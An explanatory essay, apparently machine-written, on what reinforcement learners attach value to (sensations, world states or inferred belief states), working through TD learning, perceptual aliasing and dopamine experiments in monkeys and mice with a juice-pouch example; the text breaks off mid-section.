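# What Learned Values Are About: States of the World or the Learner's Perceptual Representations

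## What does a learner attach value to when reward teaches it?

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward. An animal or a computer program acts, something good or bad follows, and the learner adjusts what it does next time. Psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers developed the theory together over the past half century, and neuroscientists now use it to explain how brains learn from experience. Its central quantity is value, an estimate of how much reward will come from here on, as distinct from the reward a learner gets now. For example, a child who has never drunk from a foil juice pouch finds a mouthful of juice rewarding, but not the sight of the pouch. After a few pouches, the child reaches for the next one as soon as it comes into view. In the theory's terms, value has moved from the juice to something that predicted it, a process called value transfer.

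It is less clear what the value has moved to. The child might now value the pouch, the look of the pouch, or the juice the child thinks is inside. The three always occur together in ordinary pouches, so nobody needs to choose between these descriptions until somebody makes a pouch that looks right but holds no juice.

### The rule

The theory divides experience into steps and calls the learner's situation at each step a state. The value of a state is the total reward the learner can expect from there on. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount, γ, between 0 and 1. One way to learn these values is to wait until all the rewards have come in and then correct the estimates. Temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects them after a single step, using the stored value of the next state to estimate all the reward still to come.

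Suppose the learner goes from state $S$ to state $S'$ and receives reward $R$ on the way. The prediction error, written δ, is

$$\delta = R + \gamma V(S') - V(S)$$

and the stored value of the state it has just left changes by

$$V(S) \leftarrow V(S) + \alpha\,\delta$$

The error is the reward, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of this state. The learner then changes the stored value of this state by the error times a learning rate, α. A positive error means things went better than the learner estimated, so the estimate rises. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe this as learning "a guess from a guess". They cite proofs that the guesses still converge on average to the true values if the learner's way of choosing actions stays fixed and the learning rate is small enough.

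A small example shows how value spreads from a reward to the states before it. Each trial has two states, "pouch in view" and then "straw in mouth", and ends with a mouthful of juice worth 10. All values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount is 0.9. Pouches turn up at unpredictable moments, so the ordinary state before one appears keeps a value of about 0.

| Trial | Error as pouch appears | Error as straw reaches mouth | Error as juice arrives | Value of "pouch in view" afterwards | Value of "straw in mouth" afterwards |
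|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 6.2 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 7.3 | 9.7 |
| Many | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

On the first trial the juice is a complete surprise, so the error is 10, and half of it is added to the value of "straw in mouth". "Pouch in view" gains nothing yet, because "straw in mouth" was still worth 0 when the child reached it. On the second trial "straw in mouth" is worth 5, so the error on reaching it is 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and half of that is added to "pouch in view". By the fifth trial the juice causes hardly any error, and most of the surprise comes when the pouch appears. The pouch itself has never delivered a reward, so all its value came through the state after it.

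The learner ends up with a cached value, a stored number it can look up without predicting again what will happen. The alternative is to keep a model of what leads to what and reason forward through it. Looking up a value is quick, but a value of 9 doesn't indicate whether it came from juice or cake.

### The same pattern in dopamine neurons

The best-known evidence that brains do something similar to this rule comes from recordings that *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed and compared with the TD error. Schultz's group had recorded single dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that send dopamine to areas involved in motivation and action, in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey got a drop of juice for touching a lever after a small light came on.

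Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired the burst at the light instead and did not respond to the juice, which was now predicted. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its resting rate when the juice would have come. These responses match the TD error, which is positive for an unpredicted reward, zero for a predicted one, and negative when a predicted reward is missing. Sutton and Barto describe a further task in which a second light, one second before the first, told the monkey which of two levers to use. The response then shifted to this earlier light.

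The learning rule does not match the neurons' behavior perfectly. If the juice comes early, the neurons respond to it, as the rule requires. But the rule also implies a dip in their activity at the usual time, when no juice comes, and Sutton and Barto report that no such dip occurs. In 1999, Suri and Schultz proposed keeping the learning rule but changing the internal signals that values attach to, so that a reward cancels the signals started by the earlier cue. How well the theory fits the brain therefore depends on what one takes the brain's states to be.

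Researchers also dispute whether brains store values as explicit numbers at all. Some critics prefer policy-gradient models, in which learning directly adjusts the tendency to act in a given situation and keeps no lasting table of values. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, answer that such models still need a short-lived estimate of value to learn, since every adjustment depends on how much reward followed the action. The question about the pouch arises either way, because a learned tendency to reach must also attach to something, whether the pouch, its look or the supposed juice.

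### World state, observation and internal state

The worked example treated "pouch in view" as a state, but seeing a foil pouch doesn't establish what situation the child is in, because the foil hides the contents. Sutton and Barto write values as functions of the environment's state in almost all of their book. In the last chapter they call this a significant limitation because, for a learner that keeps its values in a table, it amounts to assuming that the learner observes its surroundings completely, which no animal does. Fox and Loewenstein add that without full observation and some other standard assumptions, the notion of value itself needs rethinking.

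The word "state" can mean three different things. The world state is how things are outside the learner, whether or not it can sense them. For example, there is a pouch on the table and it contains apple juice. The observation is what the learner senses at one moment, in this case a patch of silver foil with a printed apple on it. The internal state is the learner's running summary of what it has observed and done so far, which might include that this pouch came out of the same box as yesterday's.

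A brain or a program cannot look up a value under the world state, because it has no access to the world state except through its senses. It can only store values under something of its own. Sutton and Barto make this explicit by giving the learner a state-update function $u$, which builds each new internal state from the old one, the last action and the new observation:

$$S_{t+1} = u(S_t, A_t, O_{t+1})$$

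In the TD rule, $S$ and $S'$ are then internal states. A crude update function keeps only the latest observation. Others keep the last several observations and actions, and more complex ones compute a probability for each possible world state, which together form a belief state. The learning rule is the same in every case, but what the value is attached to differs.

Even the best update function can't recover information that is missing from the learner's history. Sutton and Barto count an internal state as adequate if it predicts future observations as well as the learner's entire history of observations and actions would. If nothing in a child's history distinguishes a full pouch from an empty one, no summary of that history will distinguish them either, so an internal state can predict as well as the history allows and still leave open whether the pouch is full. Researchers call it state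 aliasing when two world states produce the same internal state in this way.

The model that Schultz and colleagues fitted to the monkeys shows what a value can belong to in practice. It computes the value at time $t$ as a weighted sum,

$$\hat V(t) = \sum_i w_i\, x_i(t)$$

where the signal $x_i(t)$ is 1 exactly $i$ steps after the light came on and 0 otherwise, and learning changes the weights $w_i$. Each weight belongs to an item of the form "the light came on $i$ steps ago". Juice enters only through the error that trains the weights, and the sum has no term for it. When Schultz and colleagues turn to a rat in a maze, they define its state outright as the collection of sensory cues at each position.

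The monkeys' neurons also show that the internal state includes more than the current observation. The dip for missing juice came more than a second after the light, with no other stimulus in between, so some internal signal must have tracked the time. Sutton and Barto also describe an earlier experiment by Romo and Schultz, in which monkeys learned to reach for food when they saw and heard a bin open. Most of the neurons recorded in a follow-up did not respond to the same sight and sound outside the task, which makes sense if value belongs to an internal summary that includes the context.

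Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, point out that nothing in nature gives an animal a score. Rewards reach it as sensory observations, such as the taste of an apple, and the animal has to work out their worth for itself, partly from its own condition. A drink, for example, is worth more to a thirsty animal. They call this the reward paradox. Sutton and Barto likewise compare the reward in their equations to a signal generated inside an animal's brain, not to an object or event outside it. So the 10 in the table above stands for what the child's brain produces when juice reaches the tongue. The juice usually causes that signal, and whether the juice is also what the child comes to value is part of the question.

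### The pouch and the dummy

Two pouches sit on a table. One holds juice, and the other is a sealed dummy, printed on the same press and filled with water to the same weight. A child who has drunk from many real pouches and has never encountered a dummy will reach for either. There are three ways to describe what the child values when it does.

The child may value the object, a pouch with juice in it. If so, the dummy has nothing the child values, and reaching for it is a mistake like picking up a stranger's coat because you think it's yours.

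The learner may value the appearance. In that case, the dummy has everything the child values until the child drinks, so reaching for it is not a mistake, though disappointment follows. This description is plainly right for a creature that Schultz and colleagues simulated. It had three colour-sensitive units, which measured how much of its visual field was blue, green or red, and a single adjustable weight for each. After it had met coloured blocks holding different amounts of reward, the weight for blue was the largest, because the blue blocks held the most. It had learned to value the share of its view that was blue. If the reward were taken out of a blue block, the creature would head for the block as before until further learning lowered the weight. Real dopamine neurons give a weak hint of the same thing. Schultz and colleagues note that these neurons also respond to unrewarding stimuli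 that physically resemble rewarding ones, but the neurons would also respond this way if the brain took the lookalike for a probable reward.

Or the child may value a state of the world that it infers, namely that the pouch contains juice. The look of the pouch then matters as evidence. The child still reaches for the dummy pouch because the evidence points to juice, but the value depends on that conclusion and can change with it.

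We can't tell from a single reach which of these descriptions is right. To test whether value attaches to the pouch's appearance or to the juice the child infers is inside, we could let the child watch somebody fill an identical dummy with water. If value attaches to the appearance, the child should still want that pouch until drinking from it has disappointed them, perhaps several times. If value attaches to the inferred juice, the child should want the pouch less before tasting anything. It is harder to test whether value attaches to the object itself. The learning rule can't look up a value by a pouch's actual contents, so "the object" must be wrong as a description of where the value is stored. The value may still be about the object, just as an address book entry is filed under a string of letters but is about a person.

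What reward teaches a learner to value determines whether it cares about juice at all. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner base an account of human values on a baby who learns to want juice through reward, and their account requires the baby to want the juice itself, not merely its look or taste. Given a sealed pouch of juice and a sealed dummy that looks the same, a child that values juice has reason to prefer the real pouch, shake the pouches, ask who filled them or give something up to swap the dummy for the real one, while a child that values only the look has no reason to do any of these.

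## What value do two different things get when the learner cannot tell them apart?

A child who sometimes gets a full drink pouch and sometimes a sealed dummy, and cannot tell them apart, has the same internal state in front of both. The child therefore stores one value for both and updates it each time it tries to drink from either. That value depends on how common the dummies are. It can also depend on whether the child updates its estimates after each step or waits for the final outcome.

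### What counts as aliasing

*Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1990) named this problem perceptual aliasing. *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991) described how it arises in a program that learns to move blocks. The program tracked two blocks at a time and summarized the scene in 20 bits, which included a tracked block's color and how many blocks sat on top of it. Two different piles produced the same 20 bits whenever the tracked blocks were alike.

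Merging different world states is often useful because a scene contains far more detail than any one task needs. Whitehead and Ballard call an internal state good if every world state behind it has the same value and the same best action. Two full pouches from different boxes can therefore share a good internal state, unlike a full pouch and a dummy. Chrisman's *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (1992) uses "perceptual aliasing" only for cases where the merged states require different responses. Its example is a robot that can only see forward and should back up only if a battery charger is behind it.

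*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) gives a formal definition of state aliasing. The paper is about world models for graphical interfaces, which are programs that predict what a screen will show after a given action. Let a history $h$ be everything the learner has observed and done so far, $O(h)$ the latest observation, and $P^a_h$ the probabilities of each possible next observation if the learner takes action $a$. Aliasing occurs when two histories satisfy

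$$O(h^A) = O(h^B) \quad \text{but} \quad P^a_{h^A} \neq P^a_{h^B} \ \text{ for at least one action } a$$

Suppose the user moved a file into a folder in one history and not in the other. Both histories end on the same settings page, but opening the folder will show the file only in the first.

By this definition, the child's two pouches may not be aliased. If everything the child has seen and done is the same whether the pouch on the table is full or not, there is only one history, which leads to juice with some probability and to water otherwise. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) also applies the word to a single internal state that could correspond to either of two world states, and this broader sense covers the dummy. The difference matters in practice because a better memory can keep a clue that the internal state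 dropped, but not one that the history never contained.

### One value for both pouches

Suppose a sip of juice counts as 1 and a sip of water as 0, and the sip follows the sight of the pouch so quickly that we can ignore the discount. After many real pouches, the look of a pouch has a value of 1. When the child gets a first dummy, the prediction error is 0 − 1 = −1, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the value falls to 0.9. The next pouch also starts at 0.9, even if it is full, because the child has learned one value for both. Ten real pouches in a row bring the value back to only about 0.97.

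Now suppose that 20% of pouches are dummies, in random order. When the stored value is $V$, a real pouch raises it by $0.1(1 - V)$ and a dummy lowers it by $0.1V$. These changes cancel on average when

$$0.8\,(1 - V) = 0.2\,V$$

which gives $V = 0.8$. At that point each dummy takes off 0.08 and each real pouch adds 0.02, so the value keeps moving around 0.8 without settling exactly. A smaller learning rate would make the swings smaller, but the child would then take longer to adjust if the share of dummies changed.

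The value 0.8 is wrong for a full pouch, which is worth 1, and for a dummy, which is worth 0, but it is right for a pouch picked at random from this supply. A child offered either an unknown pouch or a sure reward of 0.7 would do better on average by choosing the pouch. The learning rule has therefore produced the best single number for a learner that cannot tell full pouches from dummies.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, turn this into a general definition. They start from the fact that a world state doesn't lose its value because the learner can't see it. A full pouch still leads to juice. They therefore define the value of an observation $X$, under a fixed way of acting $\pi$, as the average of the true values of the world states behind it:

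$$V^\pi(X) = \sum_s P^\pi(s \mid X)\, V^\pi(s)$$

Here $P^\pi(s \mid X)$ is how often the world is in state $s$ when the learner observes $X$. In the pouch example, the value of $X$ is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

The weights depend on the learner's behavior as well as on the world. If the child starts taking pouches from a cupboard where half are dummies, the value of the pouches' look gradually falls to 0.5, although no pouch has changed. Singh and colleagues show that this can make it impossible to say which way of acting is best. In one of their examples, a change in behavior that raises the value of one observation lowers the value of another, so no way of acting maximizes the value of every observation. They propose using average reward per step as a single standard for judging ways of acting.

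A learner that knows nothing about the hidden states can still reach the averages in this formula by the slower method of waiting for all the rewards in each trial and averaging the totals over many trials.

### How one-step learning spreads the confusion

One-step TD relies on the stored value of the next state, and if that state is aliased, the stored value is already an average over different things. Singh and colleagues prove that, with a fixed way of acting and suitable learning rates, one-step TD converges to the solution of

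$$V(X) = \sum_s P^\pi(s \mid X)\Big[R^\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{X'} P^\pi(s, X')\, V(X')\Big]$$

where $R^\pi(s)$ is the expected reward in state $s$ and $P^\pi(s, X')$ is the probability of observing $X'$ next. If we replaced $V(X')$ with the true value of the particular world state that comes next, this would be the correct average from before. In the simple pouch example nothing comes after the sip, so the two methods agree. They can come apart when the aliased state lies in the middle of a sequence.

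Lambrechts and colleagues illustrate the difference with a version of the Tiger problem, a standard test case. A treasure is behind the left door and a tiger is behind the right door. The doors are labeled, but both rooms are completely dark. The learner can switch doors or enter, and once it enters a room it stays there forever. The treasure room gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the tiger room gives none. The learner's internal state is just its latest observation, "left door", "right door" or "dark", and it starts in any of the four possible situations with equal probability.

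Suppose the learner always enters. The treasure room is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the tiger room 0, so "dark" is worth half of $1/(1-\gamma)$ on average. The treasure door is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, because the rewards begin one step later, and the tiger door is worth 0. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.9$, "dark" is worth 5 and the treasure door 9.

One-step TD values the dark room correctly but gives both doors the same value. When the learner goes through the treasure door, it receives nothing at that step and arrives in the dark, which has a stored value of 5, so it moves the treasure door's value toward 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The same happens at the tiger door. The learner can read the labels, but the doors lead to different rewards only after the dark, and one-step TD never connects those rewards to the doors.

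| Observation | True average return | One-step TD | TD that waits ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Treasure door | 9 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Tiger door | 0 | 4.5 | 1.7 |

These values would lead to a bad decision. A learner at the tiger door can enter, which seems to be worth 4.5, or switch to the other door, which takes an extra step and so seems to be worth 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. It would enter the tiger room, although the true values are 0 for entering and 8.1 for switching.

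In the last column of the table, the learner collects ten steps of actual reward before it looks up a stored value. The doors' learned values move most of the way toward their true values, and they would get closer with a longer wait. Singh and colleagues note that methods that blend predictions over several steps also favor the better observation in cases like this, though they still miss the exact values unless the learner waits for all the reward. *Learning Policies with External Memory* similarly reports in its survey that when the learner can't observe everything, one-step methods often do poorly and methods oriented toward total reward often do very well.

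Suppose the kitchen cupboard holds only full pouches and the garage cupboard only dummies. A child can tell the cupboards apart, but the pouches look identical once they are out. If the child learns by one-step TD and remembers only the latest observation, the two cupboards end up with the same value.

Aliasing can also lead a learner the wrong way. Whitehead and Ballard describe a row of seven positions, numbered 0 to 6, with a reward of 5000 at a goal just past position 6. The discount is 0.8, and the best plan is always to move right. Positions 2 and 5 produce the same internal state, although their true values are 2048 and 4000. If the learner always moves right, and so visits both equally often, the one-step equation gives their shared internal state a value of about 2690. Position 4 then gets 0.8 times that, or about 2150. A learner at position 3 therefore finds a higher value at position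 2 than at position 4, and it learns to turn back. Position 2 is five steps from the goal, but the learner can't distinguish it from position 5, which is two steps away.

Whitehead and Ballard found that learning does not settle after this. As the learner stops reaching position 5, the shared value falls, and moving right becomes attractive again. The learner then reaches position 5 more often, the shared value rises, and the mistake comes back.

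### Aliasing bias and its remedy

Lambrechts and colleagues call the distance between the true values and the values that one-step TD converges to the aliasing bias. In the Tiger problem, the bias is 0 for the dark room and 4.5 for each door. They bound it by comparing the probabilities of world states given the learner's whole history with the probabilities given only its internal state. After the learner goes through the treasure door, it is certainly in the treasure room given its whole history, but "dark" alone makes the chance only 50%. The bound adds up such gaps over time, giving less weight to later ones. It can be very loose, and in the Tiger problem it is about twenty times the actual bias.

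If the two sets of probabilities always agree, the aliasing bias is zero, so a learner can be ignorant without having biased values. If the doors had no labels, 4.5 would be the correct value for a door, even though the learner would walk into the tiger room half the time. The value of 0.8 for pouches is also unbiased if nothing in the child's history gives information about what is inside. A perfect fake can therefore share the value of the real thing without any error in the learning. An error arises only when the learner had relevant information and left it out of its internal state.

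Lambrechts and colleagues analyze a remedy that uses fuller information during training. Their learner has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates values used only to train the actor. In a simulator, the programmers know the true state of the world, so they can give it to the critic. The critic then stores a value for each combination of world state and internal state. In the Tiger problem, it would learn 10 for being in the dark with the treasure, 0 for being in the dark with the tiger, and the correct 9 and 0 for the doors. The actor still observes only the labels and the dark, so it can work without the extra information after training ends.

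Lambrechts and colleagues prove that giving the critic information the actor can't observe removes the aliasing term from the bound on the critic's error, which tightens the bound on how far the actor falls short of the best it could do. However, the actor may fit the critic's estimates less closely, because they now depend on information it lacks. The proof also assumes linear estimates and a fixed rule for updating the internal state. Still, the paper cites practical successes with such critics, including systems that control plasma in a fusion reactor and race drones.

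Training like this improves decisions before the aliased moment, such as which cupboard to open. It doesn't help the actor decide what to do with a pouch of unknown origin already on the table. Someone must also know what is in each pouch and supply that fact throughout training. A simulator's programmers can do this, but a child's parents mostly can't.

### Having the information and using it

Outside a simulator, the learner has only its own history to help it tell such states apart, but sometimes a little history is enough. Singh and colleagues give an example with two world states that look the same. In each state, one action wins an amount $R$ and moves the learner to the other state, while the other action loses $R$ and leaves the learner where it is. A learner that always takes the same action wins at most once and then loses forever. Choosing at random breaks even on average. A learner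 that remembers its last action can alternate between the two, so it loses at most once and wins every time after that.

*The GUI Is Not the State* tests how well current systems use their history. Its benchmark, StateAliasBench, contains 800 pairs of situations from real Android apps. The two situations in each pair have the same screen and next action but different correct outcomes, because they differ in something the screen doesn't show, such as whether a file exists, what is on the clipboard, the order of a playlist or the time left on a timer. A world model gets credit for a pair only if it predicts both outcomes correctly.

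Two world models given only the current screen and the action scored 0% on all four kinds of hidden state. This was nearly guaranteed, because a model that gives one prediction for one input can't be right about both members of a pair. When given the full history of the interaction, the models got 51% and 46% of the clipboard pairs right, but no more than 14% of any other kind. When given the true hidden state, they scored between 84% and 100%. A separate small model, trained to work out the hidden state from the history, brought the average to about 80%. So the history contained most of the information the world models needed, but they couldn't extract it themselves.

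The benchmark measures predictions, not values, but the two are closely related. The best single prediction for two aliased situations is a mixture of their outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs, just as the best single value is a weighted average. A learner that computed values from such predictions would give both situations the same value.

A learner can even merge things that its current input distinguishes. In *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs*, El Asri and Trischler (2019) trained small recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal summary from one step to the next, on a maze with a junction and two dead ends. Going right at the junction incurs a penalty of 0.5 and leads to a dead end where the best move earns 0.7, for a total of 0.2. Going left incurs a penalty of 0.7, but the best move there earns 1, so left is the better route, with a total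 of 0.3. A learner that gives both dead ends the same value will go right, because the penalty is smaller.

The networks received a distinct input for each location. Even so, with the most basic policy-gradient training, which estimates no values, two types of network settled on the worse route in 14 and 10 of 50 runs. In a failed run that El Asri and Trischler examined, the network's internal summaries for the two dead ends quickly became almost identical. Both dead ends called for the same action, so training did little to make the network distinguish them. When the researchers changed the rewards so that the dead ends called for different actions, failures dropped to 0 and 4.

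Networks trained to estimate values did not merge the dead ends, because the rewards there were different and a shared summary would have made the estimates wrong. The networks were tiny, with a summary of two numbers, so the result may not hold for larger ones. But the result suggests that a learner could give a real pouch and a visibly different dummy the same internal state if its training rewarded it only for reaching, and reaching was the right response to both.

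## Does the brain attach value to sensations or to inferred states of the world?

A learner whose senses leave open which of two situations it is in can still treat one as more likely than the other. A child who knows that a fifth of the pouches are dummies can give the next pouch a 0.8 probability of being full, and can change that number after shaking the pouch. Theorists proposed some time ago that brains attach value to belief states, which are internal states made up of such probabilities. Since 2017, several laboratories have tested this idea by measuring dopamine in mice.

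### The value of a belief

To get the value of a belief state, multiply the value of each possible world state by its probability and add up the results:

$$V(b) = \sum_s b(s)\,V(s)$$

Here $b(s)$ is the probability that the learner assigns to state $s$. If a full pouch is worth 1 and a dummy 0, a child with no other information values the next pouch at 0.8. Plain averaging gave the same value, so the belief makes no difference at this point.

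Now suppose the dummies contain no air, so they seldom slosh. A dummy stays silent 90% of the time when the child shakes it, and a real pouch only 10% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance of a dummy after silence:

$$P(\text{dummy} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69$$

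After a silent shake, the value of the pouch drops to 0.31, although the child has tasted nothing. After a slosh, the chance of a dummy is 0.02/0.74, or about 0.03, and the value rises to 0.97. A second silent shake raises the chance of a dummy to about 0.95, provided the two shakes are independent.

The child also has to learn what full pouches and dummies are worth. Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018), in *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, use a version of the TD rule for this. The learner keeps one weight $w_s$ for each possible state and predicts the reward by multiplying each weight by that state's probability and adding up. After a reward $r$, every weight changes in proportion to how probable its state was:

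$$\delta = r - V(b), \qquad \Delta w_s = \alpha\,\delta\,b(s)$$

Suppose the child already distinguishes full pouches from dummies but starts with a weight of 0.8 for both. A pouch stays silent, the child drinks from it anyway and gets water. The error is −0.8. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight for dummies falls by 0.055 and the weight for full pouches by 0.025, because the child thought a dummy was more likely. Over many pouches, the weight for full pouches moves toward 1 and the weight for dummies toward 0. This happens only because some pouches slosh and others don't. If the child gave every pouch a 0.8 probability of being full, any pair of weights that averaged out to 0.8 at that probability would predict the juice equally well.

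### Telling inference apart from a well-trained sensation

A child with a much simpler way of learning could arrive at the same values. If the child stored one value for "foil pouch that sloshes" and another for "foil pouch that stays silent", and drank from enough of both, the values would settle near 0.97 and 0.31, even if the child had no idea that dummies exist. So sensible behavior toward familiar sensations is weak evidence for belief states.

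The two accounts make different predictions when the same sensation occurs in two hidden situations. A learner that stores value only under the sensation has one value for it, while a learner that infers the situation can expect a lot on one occasion and little on another, depending on what happened just before. The accounts also differ when an outcome in one place carries information about another. Suppose each week either the kitchen cupboard or the garage cupboard holds full juice pouches, and the other holds dummies. A child who infers which cupboard is full and finds juice in the kitchen should now value the garage cupboard less without having opened it.

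Some learners without beliefs can also produce these effects, for example by storing a separate value for each recent sequence of outcomes or by lowering the value of options they did not choose. Researchers therefore need to compare models as well as find an effect.

### Waiting for a reward that may not come

Starkweather, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine reward prediction errors reflect hidden-state inference across time*, compared two tasks in which an odor signaled a reward that arrived after a variable wait. The only difference was that the reward came on every trial in one task and on 90% of trials in the other.

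When the reward was certain, the dopamine response to it got smaller the longer the animal had waited. This makes sense if the animal expects the reward more strongly as fewer possible moments for it remain. When the reward came only 90% of the time, the pattern reversed, and the response got larger with the wait.

The belief account explains the reversal with two hidden states, "reward still on its way" and "this trial is already over". In the 90% task, if half of the usual delivery times have passed without a reward, the chance that one is still coming is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. After 95% of those times have passed, it is about 0.31. A reward that arrives then is quite unexpected, so the prediction error is large. In the task where reward always comes, the chance stays at 1. Starkweather and colleagues concluded that the brain's learning rule combines cached values with inference about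 hidden states.

In a follow-up, *Medial prefrontal cortex shapes dopamine reward prediction errors under state uncertainty*, Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida (2018) looked for a brain region that supplies the inference. They trained four mice on each task, with waits between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds, and found the same opposite trends. They also checked whether mice are bad at timing long waits. In the 90% task, rewards that followed another odor always came after 2.8 seconds. These rewards produced a smaller response than rewards that arrived after 2.8 seconds when the wait was variable. The length of the wait could not explain the difference because it was the same in both cases.

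The researchers then used a drug to silence many neurons on one side of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The rising trend in the 90% task disappeared, but the falling trend in the certain task remained, even though it also depends on keeping track of time. The region therefore seems to matter more for working out whether a reward is coming at all than for measuring how long the animal has waited.

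However, the dopamine neurons still received some prediction of the reward. In the 90% task, their responses to it were only about 55% as large as their responses to an unexpected reward. The drug caused a partial, one-sided loss of inference, which changed the dopamine signal but did not detectably change any measure of the animals' licking.

### One odor before two sizes of reward

Babayan and colleagues tested a case where the same sensation occurs in two hidden situations. Eleven mice smelled the same odor before every reward. In some blocks of five trials the reward was 1 microliter of sugar water, and in others it was 10. A tone marked the start of each block but did not indicate the reward size, so the mice could learn it only from the first reward. Each mouse went through nearly 4,000 trials of each size.

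On some days, the researchers replaced 3 of the 30 blocks with blocks of 2, 4, 6 or 8 microliters. A learner with a single value for the odor should compare each amount with the average, so its prediction error should rise linearly with the amount. A learner that has come to expect either a small block or a big one should instead compare each amount with what it expects from the block it thinks it is in. On the second trial of a 4-microliter block, it should think it is probably in a small block and get more than it expected, while in an 8-microliter block it should think it is probably in a big one and get less.

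The table shows results calculated from the paper's formulas, on a scale where 1 microliter is 0 and 10 microliters is 1. The calculation assumes equal starting probabilities and a noise variance of 0.1 in the mouse's sense of the amount, which is within the range the paper allows.

| Reward (microliters) | On the 0–1 scale | Error with one value of 0.5 for the odor | Probability of a big block after the first trial | Error with a belief state |
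|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.11 | −0.39 | 0.02 | +0.09 |
| 4 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.16 | +0.17 |
| 6 | 0.56 | +0.06 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 8 | 0.78 | +0.28 | 0.94 | −0.16 |
| 10 | 1 | +0.50 | 0.99 | +0.01 |

Babayan and colleagues measured dopamine neurons' activity through an optical fiber, using a protein that glows brighter when the neurons are active. On the first trial of a block, the response to the reward rose steadily with the amount, so the neurons could register the new sizes. On the second trial, the response no longer rose steadily with the amount, and only models with belief states reproduced this pattern. From the second trial to the third, mice licked more in anticipation when the new amount was fairly small and less when it was fairly large, as the last column of the table would suggest.

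The researchers fitted six models to the dopamine responses, two without belief states and four with them. The best was a belief-state model in which the mouse's starting expectation depended on the previous block. Its values also correlated better with anticipatory licking than those of the best model without belief states. The licking was a fairer test because the researchers had not used it to fit either model.

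When a new block began after a small one, the mice licked more, as if they expected a change, but the dopamine response to the first odor mainly reflected the block that had just ended. Across all trials, the odor response also did not favor the belief-state model over its rival. The evidence for belief states in this experiment comes mostly from the response to the reward.

### A reward at one port lowers the value of the other

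Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, tested whether an outcome in one place changes the value of another. Eighteen mice chose between a left and a right port, and the choice gave them access to an upper or a lower port. Each choice led to its usual port 80% of the time and to the other port 20% of the time. In some blocks the upper port gave a reward 80% of the time and the lower one 20%, in others it was the reverse, and in the rest both gave a reward 50% of the time.

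The payout rates of the two ports were mirror images, so a reward at one was also evidence about the other. If we leave out the even blocks and assume a mouse starts with no idea which port is better, both ports are worth 0.5. After a reward at the upper port, that port is 80% likely to be the good one, by Bayes' rule. The upper port is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the lower one is worth 0.32, even though the mouse has not visited it.

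After reaching a reward by the usual route, the mice tended to repeat their first choice. After reaching one by the unusual route, they tended to switch to the choice that usually led there. A mouse that repeated whatever preceded a reward would not have switched. This pattern could come from inference, but it could also come from a strategy in which the animal learns the layout of the task, keeps separate values for the upper and lower ports, and plans ahead using both.

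When a mouse had just received a reward at one port and then reached the other, its dopamine response was lower as soon as the second port lit up. The effect appeared in the midbrain and in two areas that receive dopamine from it. If the two ports had separate values, a reward at one would have left the response to the other unchanged, so the value behind the dopamine signal did not belong only to the port that had delivered the reward.

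The researchers then tested whether the dopamine signal changed the animals' choices. In seven mice, they used light to activate dopamine neurons when the outcome was revealed, which was when natural dopamine responses were largest. This had no effect on the next choice. They calculated that the data were about 21 times as likely if the stimulation did nothing as if it acted like a reward. Inhibiting the neurons at the same moment in another seven mice also left the next choice unchanged. The stimulation could reinforce behavior under other conditions. The same mice would poke a port to receive it, and when it came right after the first choice, they became more likely to repeat that choice.

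A reward can therefore both strengthen the value of what the animal has just done and provide information about the state of the world. In this task, the second effect dominated from one trial to the next. The paper compares this to how people don't relearn the value of going to work every Saturday morning, because they already know what day it is.

To show how this could work, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues built a two-part neural network. The first part, which modeled the frontal cortex, learned only to predict the next observation from past observations and actions. Its activity came to reflect which port was currently better. The second part, which modeled the basal ganglia, used prediction errors to learn values and actions from that activity. After training, the researchers froze all the connections. The network still adjusted its choices after each reward, because the reward changed its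 activity and therefore which learned values applied.

### What happens without the inference, and what else could explain it

Mishchanchuk, Gregoriou and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*, looked for a representation of the hidden state in the brain. Their mice chose between two levers, one of which gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 10%. These probabilities swapped, without any signal to the mouse, after 10 to 32 choices of the better lever. A simple value learner would gradually lower the value of the old lever and raise that of the new one, whereas a mouse using inference would work out which of two hidden states it was in.

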